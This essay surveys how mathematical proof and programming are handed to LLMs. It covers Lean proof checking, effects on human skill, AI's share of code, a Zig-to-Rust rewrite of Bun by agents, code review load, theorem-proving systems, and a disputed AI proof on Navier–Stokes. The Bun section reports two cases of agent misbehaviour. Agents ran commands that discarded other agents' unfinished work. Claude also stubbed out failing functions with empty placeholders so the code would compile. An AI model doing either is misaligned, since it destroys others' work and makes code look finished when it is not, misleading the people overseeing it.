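# Handing proof and programming to LLMs: what people stop being able to do, and what formal verification preserves

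## What is a verifiable task, and what can people lose by handing it over?

A verifiable task is conceptual work in which fixed rules can settle whether the result is right. Mathematical proof and computer programming are two examples. Someone can check that each step of a proof follows, or run a program and compare its output with the output they wanted. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge collections of text to produce text and code, now do much of this work, often as agents that carry a task through many steps, using tools and running code. Delegation means letting such a system produce the result instead of producing it oneself.

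When someone delegates a task to an AI, the result may be correct, and a machine may have confirmed it. But the person may not understand the result or be able to produce or check it without the AI.

### Proofs, programs and the tools that check them

A proof is an argument that a statement must hold in every case. An October 2026 Indian Express article on AI and mathematics uses the example that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Checking a few pairs shows the pattern but cannot rule out an exception, so a proof has to cover all pairs at once. An even number is a whole number added to itself, so any two even numbers can be written as i + i and j + j. Their sum is (i + j) + (i + j), which is also a whole number added to itself. This works for any whole numbers i and j, so the sum is always even.

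Programmers mostly check programs with tests, which run the code on inputs whose right answers are known. Suppose a function returns "even" only when a number's last digit is 2, 4, 6 or 8. It passes tests on 4, 7, 12 and 35 but fails on 10, because its author forgot zero. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A programmer can cover every input by writing a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and proving that the code meets it.

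Long proofs are also hard for people to check. The mathematician Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, that ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. A proof assistant is a program that does this by mechanically checking statements and proofs that people write in a formal language. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI does it.

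Current work on AI and mathematics mostly uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Berlin research institute ZIB (2024) introduces Lean with the even-number theorem. A lightly simplified version runs:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hn
  use i + j
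  rw [hi, hj]
  ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, in which m and n are integers, hm and hn are the hypotheses that m and n are even, and the claim is that m + n is even. The remaining five lines are the proof. The two `obtain` lines unpack the hypotheses, naming a number i with m = i + i and a number j with n = j + j. The line `use i + j` proposes i + j as the number whose double should equal m + n. Then `rw` replaces m and n by their doubles, and `ring`, an automatic procedure for algebra, confirms that the two sides are equal. While the author types, the editor displays the available hypotheses and the goal left to prove. An author who wants to settle the statement first can write `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean marks the theorem as unfinished.

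Commands such as `rw` and `ring` are tactics, small programs that each build a piece of the full proof in Lean's core language. The kernel, a deliberately small part of Lean, only checks the finished proof. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic builds. *What is the kernel?*, by the developer ammkrn, adds that people can extract a proof and verify it without trusting the rest of the software. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so people have to judge whether that statement faithfully translates what its author meant. For example, Lean's own tutorial proves the theorem for natural numbers and defines "even" as twice some number, whereas mathlib, the shared library that ZIB's version draws on, defines it as a number added to itself, and a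 reader has to see that the two definitions agree.

Mathlib makes serious formalisation practical because authors can reuse what others have already proved. In 2026 it contained about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*.

Proofs and programs are also closely related through the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a statement corresponds to a type (the label a programming language uses for a kind of data) and a proof of that statement corresponds to a program that produces a value of that type. For example, a proof that P implies Q is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Lean relies on this correspondence to be both a programming language and a proof assistant.

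### Closed and open domains

Proof is the clearest example of a closed domain, a field in which people have settled in advance what counts as a right answer. Programming is only partly closed. Tests can settle whether a function sorts a list, but not whether the company should have built the product or whether next year's staff will find the code easy to change. Mathematics has an open part too. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM work on formal mathematics, stresses throughout that a kernel's acceptance of a proof does not show that the theorem is new or significant.

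Ethical and strategic decisions are hard to verify for different reasons. Two people who disagree about which patient should get the last hospital bed often disagree about the rules themselves, so a checker has no agreed rules to apply. In strategy, a firm that enters a new market finds out years later how it went and never finds out how staying away would have gone.

Plenty of ordinary work lies in between. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei arranges tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but showing that it benefits people in general would take years.

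*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two costs for every task, the cost of having a machine produce the output and the cost of having a person verify it. In its model, handing over a task makes sense only when both are low. The cost of verifying includes the time an error could go undetected, so it rises steeply for work with slow feedback, such as strategy. It also depends on the checker's experience. If that experience comes from having done the work, heavy delegation could eventually make checking more expensive.

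### Why checkable work went to AI early

A checker is first useful while developers are training a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, gets a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score can come from running tests on code or from checking a formal proof with the proof assistant's kernel, so no human has to grade the attempt. Jiang and colleagues describe several variants. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an LLM trained to write Lean proofs, was rewarded when Lean accepted its proofs. Another method rewards each valid tactic and marks the first one that fails, which gives the model more to learn from than a single pass or fail at the end. A third adds accepted proofs to the training examples.

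Such practice requires a system that can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get a reward for each, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025). Proving a theorem in Lean meets all three conditions, while a real negotiation meets hardly any. O'Reilly quotes Karpathy's conclusion that the more verifiable a job is, the easier it is to automate, but cautions that verification may be harder than training the models.

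Wei makes the stronger claim that AI will solve any task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that help: agreement on what a good answer is, checks that take seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, a close match between the check and real quality, and a way to rank answers by how good they are. He explains persuasively why easy checking helps AI improve, but he supports the universal claim less well. His evidence is that AI has solved most established benchmarks, but he also notes that benchmarks which are hard to check would struggle to become popular, so the sample favours his conclusion. Easy checking cannot be enough by itself, since people had proof assistants for decades before LLMs could write proofs worth submitting to them. Programming also attracted AI developers for other reasons, including the enormous amount of code already available for training.

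The second use of a checker comes after training, when it picks the good attempt out of many. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 95% in 300 (1 − 0.99^300). On average, three of the 300 attempts will be right. Without a checker, someone has to find those three by reading, which takes a hundred hours at twenty minutes per attempt. With a checker, even this model becomes a fairly dependable source of solutions.

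Real models behave this way on individual problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that when Pythia language models were tested on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, the chance of failing every attempt at a given problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts. But if the chance of success per attempt is one in a million, 300 attempts raise it only to 0.03%, and if it is zero, no number of attempts will help. Developers have therefore used very large numbers of attempts. Jiang and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as solving 63.5% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of formal theorems, with a limit of 32 search runs of 6,400 generations each.

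Selecting the programs that pass a checker is only as reliable as the checker. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass a thin set of tests. Two out of three accepted programs will then be wrong, and more attempts will not improve that ratio. A proof assistant's kernel is far stricter than most test suites, which is one reason developers value formal proof for training models.

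### What a person may stop being able to do

Conceptual work takes several abilities, and delegating it may not affect them all equally. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting, and asks which the person still performs. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, follow a cycle of framing the problem, prompting the AI, interpreting the output and verifying it. Six abilities cover proof and programming.

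| Competence | In a proof | In a program |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a solution | Finding that i + j is the number to use | Writing the function that detects even numbers |
| Reading a solution | Following each line to the conclusion | Tracing what the code does with a given input |
| Finding its faults | Spotting a step that does not follow | Noticing that the function fails on 10 |
| Stating what is wanted | Writing the theorem so that it means what one intends | Writing the specification or the tests |
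| Explaining why it works | Showing why two doubles add up to a double | Showing why the last digit is enough to decide |
| Judging whether a claim is plausible | Doubting that two odd numbers have an odd sum, before seeing any proof | Doubting that a program can sort a list without reading all of it |

An AI that writes the solution directly replaces the first competence. The effect on the other five depends on how the person works. Someone who asks why the code has its form and tries to break it practises several of them, while someone who accepts whatever passes the tests practises almost none. Varone and colleagues propose that people who actively verify AI output are more likely to build and keep expertise. This is their paper's central proposition, but it is still a hypothesis to test, because the paper is conceptual and its own material is a preliminary set of 16 interviews with university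 staff and students who write research software. The interviews do show that checking is uneven. One participant opened the code only when the results failed a "sniff test", relying on the last competence in the table to protect all the others.

Researchers assess what has happened to a person by unaided performance, meaning what he or she can do once the AI is gone. Fan gives this a simple notation. Let Y be the quality of the work produced with the AI, K₀ the person's unaided capability at the start and K₁ the same capability after a period of use. The change is

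$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0 .$$

Nothing about Y fixes ΔK. Excellent assisted work can go with a gain, a loss or no change at all.

Using AI can keep people from forming a new skill or cause them to lose one they already had. When skill formation fails, ΔK stays near zero where it should have risen. Testing one learner before and after can miss this, so the learner has to be compared with similar learners who worked without the AI. In skill loss, or deskilling, a skill declines through lack of practice. ΔK is then negative, though the decline may take years to become visible. Professionals can also fail to form skills since, as Fan points out, a professional learning an unfamiliar software library is still forming the skill in that domain. Fan also cites learning research to explain why delegation might hinder skill formation in particular. People learn partly through the effortful parts of a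 task, such as recalling, monitoring and correcting their own errors, so an assistant that takes over this effort may also reduce the learning.

Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, adapt it to a new case and say where it would fail. Someone who understands the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can adapt it to multiples of three by writing each number as i + i + i. They can also see why it fails for odd numbers, where the two leftover 1s add up to 2 and make the sum even.

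ZIB's example shows that a correct proof requires little of this. Lean's `exact?` command searches for a ready-made proof, and for this theorem it proposes a single line citing a library result on when a sum is even. The kernel accepts that line as well as the longer proof, though ZIB notes that the line is much harder to read. A person who pastes it in has a machine-checked theorem but may have no idea why it is true. A twelve-year-old can understand the theorem through the argument about doubles without being able to write Lean. A student who has memorised the five-line proof can reproduce it unaided but may be lost when the question changes to multiples of three.

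## How much of programming has moved to LLM systems?

Programmers have handed over their work one part at a time, starting with the typing. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, traces this back to IntelliSense, a 1996 Visual Basic feature that suggested names that could come next in a line. It saved programmers some remembering and typing, but it only looked up names, so they still wrote all the logic themselves.

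In July 2021 OpenAI published a paper on Codex, an LLM it had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Codex could write a whole function from an English description. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with hidden tests, it solved 28.8% on the first attempt. GitHub Copilot, which was built on Codex and became generally available in June 2022, suggested code as the programmer typed. Its users no longer wrote every line, but they still decided what each function should do and saw each suggestion in the place where it would go.

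Chat-based editing came next, and Cursor, a code editor, established the approach from 2023. The programmer describes a change in ordinary language, the model writes the code, and the programmer reads and tests the proposed edit. Agents such as Claude Code followed in 2024 and 2025. They run the tests themselves and try again after a failure, so they do much of the routine debugging work of running the program, reading the error, guessing at the cause and trying a fix. The programmer still states the task and judges the result.

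Some programmers have also stopped reading the code, which Karpathy named "vibe coding" in February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison excludes cases where someone has reviewed, tested and understood the LLM-written code, and Michels and colleagues adopt his distinction. The most extreme case they cite is the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents on one project without reading their code or following individual tasks. He has since joined OpenAI, so he has an interest in how people see this way of working.

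### How much of the code AI writes

Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of its new code, and later reported 50% and then 75%. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Merging means adding a change to the shared code, usually after the author proposes it in a pull request, which colleagues can review.

Each company defines its own measure of how much code AI writes, and the result depends heavily on the definition. Suppose an engineer accepts 80 routine lines from an AI and writes the 20 difficult ones by hand. The AI's share is 80% if the company counts lines, but 100% if it counts pull requests in which AI played a part. The share changes again if the engineer later rewrites half of the 80 lines. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that labels whole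 pull requests as AI-authored. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests had that label.

Outside researchers get much lower numbers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved changes) by 170,000 GitHub developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI, and finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. Its methods detected no AI use in early 2024, which suggests few false positives, but they miss AI use that leaves no trace, so 17% is best read as a minimum.

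The highest shares of AI-written code come from companies that sell AI coding tools or have pushed hard to adopt them. No comparable figure exists for the industry as a whole. None of these measures distinguishes changes an AI typed to an engineer's exact instructions from changes that nobody understood.

### Moving Bun to a new language

One large job shows more clearly than the percentages what people still do. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version by hand in a year, in a language called Zig. In May 2026, he had a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translate all of Bun, 535,496 lines excluding comments, into another language, Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the job in detail.

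His reason was a long list of memory bugs. A Zig programmer has to write the code that releases each block of memory. Releasing a block too early or twice can crash the program, and forgetting to release it makes the program use more and more memory. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

Sumner made the main decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and Sumner read over their conclusions. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

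For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. In one of these adversarial reviews, the reviewer saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer noticed that it freed a block of memory while another library still held a pointer to it, which would have led to a second free later. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once and produced some 1,300 lines a minute.

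Sumner also had to catch the agents' mistakes. Early on, some agents ran commands that put aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. He then had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. In both cases he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

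The strongest check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. Because it is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig one. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change, eleven days after the start. The change added more than a million lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

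Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, code inside Bun's Zig `assert` runs in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the version users receive. One `debug_assert!` contained a step the program needed, so a feature worked in developers' copies but broke for some users.

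Sumner works for the company whose model did the job, and nobody else has confirmed his estimates of time and cost. Willison (2026) did confirm that people are using the result. He searched the installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

The job was also unusually suitable for delegation, because the old program served as a complete description of what the new one had to do and the tests already existed. Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but not all of it. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. That is plausible for a close translation, but the argument would not apply to a new program of a million lines, which has no earlier version to understand.

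### What happens to review

Most companies have no such test suite and rely heavily on developers to review each other's changes. A study by He and colleagues covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

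Because part of that rise may have other causes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. That gave a gain of about 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

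The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. If early 2025 is the baseline for both volume and review, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

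Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

This has not obviously lowered quality at the company. Reverts, which undo a merged change, did not become a larger share of pull requests, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both are coarse measures that miss faults nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works today but that no one on the team could safely change next year. He and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

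The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period, and that the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without AI.

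*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports much less review. Of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI, 79% had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. The difference may come from the kinds of project, because paid staff in an organisation have colleagues to review their code, unlike a volunteer who maintains a project alone. More surprisingly, AI-assisted changes from people with little prior involvement in a project went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from its core members.

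Reviewers have complained about this imbalance of effort. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Another reviewer described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", which means the author had not read it. Some teams responded by refusing pull requests above 500 lines or requiring authors to review their own code first. Baltes and colleagues found the posts by searching for "AI slop", which selected people who were already unhappy, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is.

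### What programmers still do themselves

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, surveyed 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers. They rated 26 statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The two ratings differed significantly for twelve statements. The table gives the average ratings for some of those twelve and, in its last four rows, for activities whose ratings did not differ significantly.

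| Activity or experience | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 2.46 | 4.19 |
| Entering a state of deep focus | 3.02 | 4.25 |
| Stepping through code with a debugger | 2.69 | 3.92 |
| Having control over design and architecture | 3.38 | 4.54 |
| Talking through technical problems with colleagues | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| Reviewing other developers' pull requests | 3.25 | 3.92 |
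| Breaking a large problem into smaller parts | 3.67 | 4.23 |
| Switching between tasks | 3.96 | 3.40 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 4.04 | 4.15 |
| Solving hard problems alone | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Restructuring existing code | 4.04 | 3.92 |
| Writing large blocks of original code | 3.52 | 3.44 |

Respondents also lost track of what a piece of code was supposed to do more often. Several of the activities that declined, such as stepping through code, breaking problems down and reading other people's work, give programmers practice in the skills they need to check an AI's output.

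A non-significant difference does not by itself show that an activity stayed the same, particularly in a sample of 48, so Mali and colleagues tested whether each remaining difference was reliably smaller than half a point. Four activities passed: finding and fixing bugs, solving hard problems alone, repeating the same kind of task, and rushing to meet deadlines. Solving hard problems and rushing only just passed.

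Writing original code did not pass. Its averages are nearly equal because 20 people rated it higher with AI and 16 rated it lower. Some respondents may count code an agent wrote at their request as code they wrote, and the survey did not define "programming with AI" precisely enough to rule this out. The result is therefore weak evidence that programmers still write as much code as they did.

People with at least five years' experience reported an average drop of 0.64 points across all items, compared with 0.10 for those with less. The less experienced group had only 14 members, and Mali and colleagues chose the five-year cutoff after collecting the data.

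### More code, and somewhat more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only about 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

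Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still perform. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human work rises by only about 2.5%. The two behave more like the flour and eggs in a recipe than like butter and margarine. A standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, gives output Y from AI work A and human work H:

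$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 A^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If A = H = 1, then Y = 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1 gives Y ≈ 1.24. Even unlimited AI work would raise Y only to about 1.26. The exact numbers depend on the weights, but they show how 180% more activity can yield about 30% more releases. To release much more, a company would have to expand or automate the human steps too, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with review.

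In an earlier randomised trial, run in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks. According to Mali and colleagues, the developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Studies that rely on programmers' own impressions, including the 2026 survey, should therefore be treated with caution. As a measure of speed, the trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested the tools of early 2025, before the agents that produced most of the gains above.

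Its result may still reflect the kind of code involved. Michels and colleagues note that other field experiments found developers completing 26% more tasks a week with AI, and conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows people down, on mature projects. Nobody had designed a study to test this. Data from He and colleagues partly fit the conjecture. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

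Bun was five years old and half a million lines long when agents translated it in eleven days, which the conjecture would not predict. But the agents could find out at any time whether they had broken something, because a million automatic checks covered the old behaviour. In an older project without such tests, the few people who remember how the code is supposed to work have to find what broke.

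## How much of mathematical proof has moved to LLM systems?

The agents that translated Bun relied on tests that its programmers had spent years writing. A mathematician who can state a theorem in Lean gets a stricter check without having to write tests, and AI developers built their first strong proving systems around that check. More recent systems often find a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean.

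### How proving systems work

A system that works inside Lean builds a proof one tactic at a time. The model reads the proof state, which is the hypotheses and goals that Lean displays, and proposes a tactic. Lean returns either an error or a new state. For example, in a proof that the sum of two even numbers, m = i + i and n = j + j, is even, the tactic `use i + j` leaves an equation that algebra can finish. Lean also accepts `use i`, but the remaining goal, m + n = i + i, does not follow from the hypotheses, so no continuation can prove it.

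With ten plausible tactics at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, therefore learned to rank the tactics worth trying in a given state (the policy) and to estimate how promising the state is (the value). Monte Carlo tree search uses both to expand mostly the states that look best. It also tries neglected states sometimes and revises its estimates as branches succeed or fail.

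AlphaProof also needed far more formal problems than people had written. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate ordinary problems into millions of Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. It learned from the attempts that Lean accepted and moved on to harder problems. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage because Lean could still check proofs or disproofs of the resulting statements. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on those before returning to the original.

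A model that reasons in ordinary language works without Lean. It reasons at length, drops approaches that fail, and ends with a proof in prose. It can draw on all published mathematics, including fields that mathlib hardly covers. But nothing ensures that each step follows from the last, and a developer choosing the best of many attempts needs people or another model to judge them. Jiang and colleagues caution that a model's critique of a proof is weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check.

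Agents can combine the two approaches. In one common design, a model drafts a proof in prose and turns it into a Lean outline, with `sorry` in place of each intermediate proof. Agents then work on the gaps separately, search mathlib for useful theorems, and use Lean's error messages to repair what fails. The system keeps the accepted pieces and a record of failed attempts, so later agents do not have to start over. Training a model specifically to prove theorems is not always necessary. Numina-Lean-Agent, one of the systems in Jiang and colleagues' survey, gives a general-purpose coding agent access to Lean instead.

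Checking a proof in pieces greatly improves the odds. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and five complete attempts succeed about 0.5% of the time. If Lean checks each step separately and the agent can try each one up to five times, the chance of finishing is

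$$\left(1-0.5^5\right)^{10}\approx 0.73 .$$

Neither method takes more than 50 tries at a step. But the gain depends on the outline. If one of the ten intermediate statements is false, no number of attempts will prove it.

### From contest problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the main international contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, after experts translated the problems into the systems' formal languages, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof worked on the problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry, using a language model to propose extra points and lines and a symbolic engine to derive what follows from them. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025,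 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, a gold-medal score, from models that worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

Standard tests also became too easy. On miniF2F, the best result that Jiang and colleagues list for 2021 is 29.2%. Seed-Prover later solved 243 of the 244 test problems, although the two systems had different amounts of computing power. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has much harder questions, with the hardest in Tier 4. But FrontierMath grades final answers, so a high score does not show that a model can write a proof.

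All these problems had known solutions. Open problems are a harder test. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which come from the large collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

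A proof assistant could not have caught this error, because checking whether a result is new requires searching the literature. That search was the task GPT-5 had actually done well. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that such searches were AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

That assessment soon became outdated. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem from 1946, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The conjecture concerned when one set of polynomial formulas can undo the effect of another.

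### The Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0 .$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, which can concentrate motion in a small region, while the viscosity term smooths the motion out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

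The official Navier–Stokes problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly. Under C and D, some smooth starting motion and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up, while the total energy stays finite. This answers the prize question, but it does not settle what happens without an outside force, because A and C could both be true.

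OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium problem and to several easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and proved that these equations can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass the most useful findings between them.

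The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a proof roughly 88 hours after the launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Work on Navier–Stokes alone used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments a model produces. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

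This account comes from OpenAI, but outsiders have examined the result. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, although his team found that it does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

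### Who deserves the credit

The rumour that OpenAI heard concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked on these equations for nearly a year, and their progress sped up in mid-August as they used AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster posted their result the night before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Their result, like much recent work on the problem, extended a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two teams proved related but different statements.

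| Breakdown proved for | Viscosity | Outside force | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler equations | No | Yes | Buckmaster and Alpöge, using AI models |
| Unforced Euler equations | No | No | OpenAI's agents |
| Forced Navier–Stokes equations | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's agents |

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI took its direction from his and Alpöge's unpublished work. In a statement that Scientific American reported, he alleged that OpenAI prompted its model only after information about their method had reached the company. He and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex sessions, and he says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and got no clear answer. He also alleges that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to leave Alpöge off any joint paper because Alpöge works for a competitor.

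OpenAI denies using their work. It says that none of its researchers or agents saw any of it before the pair made it public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also says its proofs differ significantly from theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler equations and says it offered to announce the results together. Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory.

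The two sides agree on the timing, since OpenAI itself says the rumour prompted its effort. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful to a competitor, because it suggests that the problem is within reach. The two sides dispute whether anything more specific reached OpenAI. The company considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but concedes that it cannot rule this out. Publishing the prompts would show what its researchers told the agents, but not what the model had learned in training.

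### OpenAI's October releases

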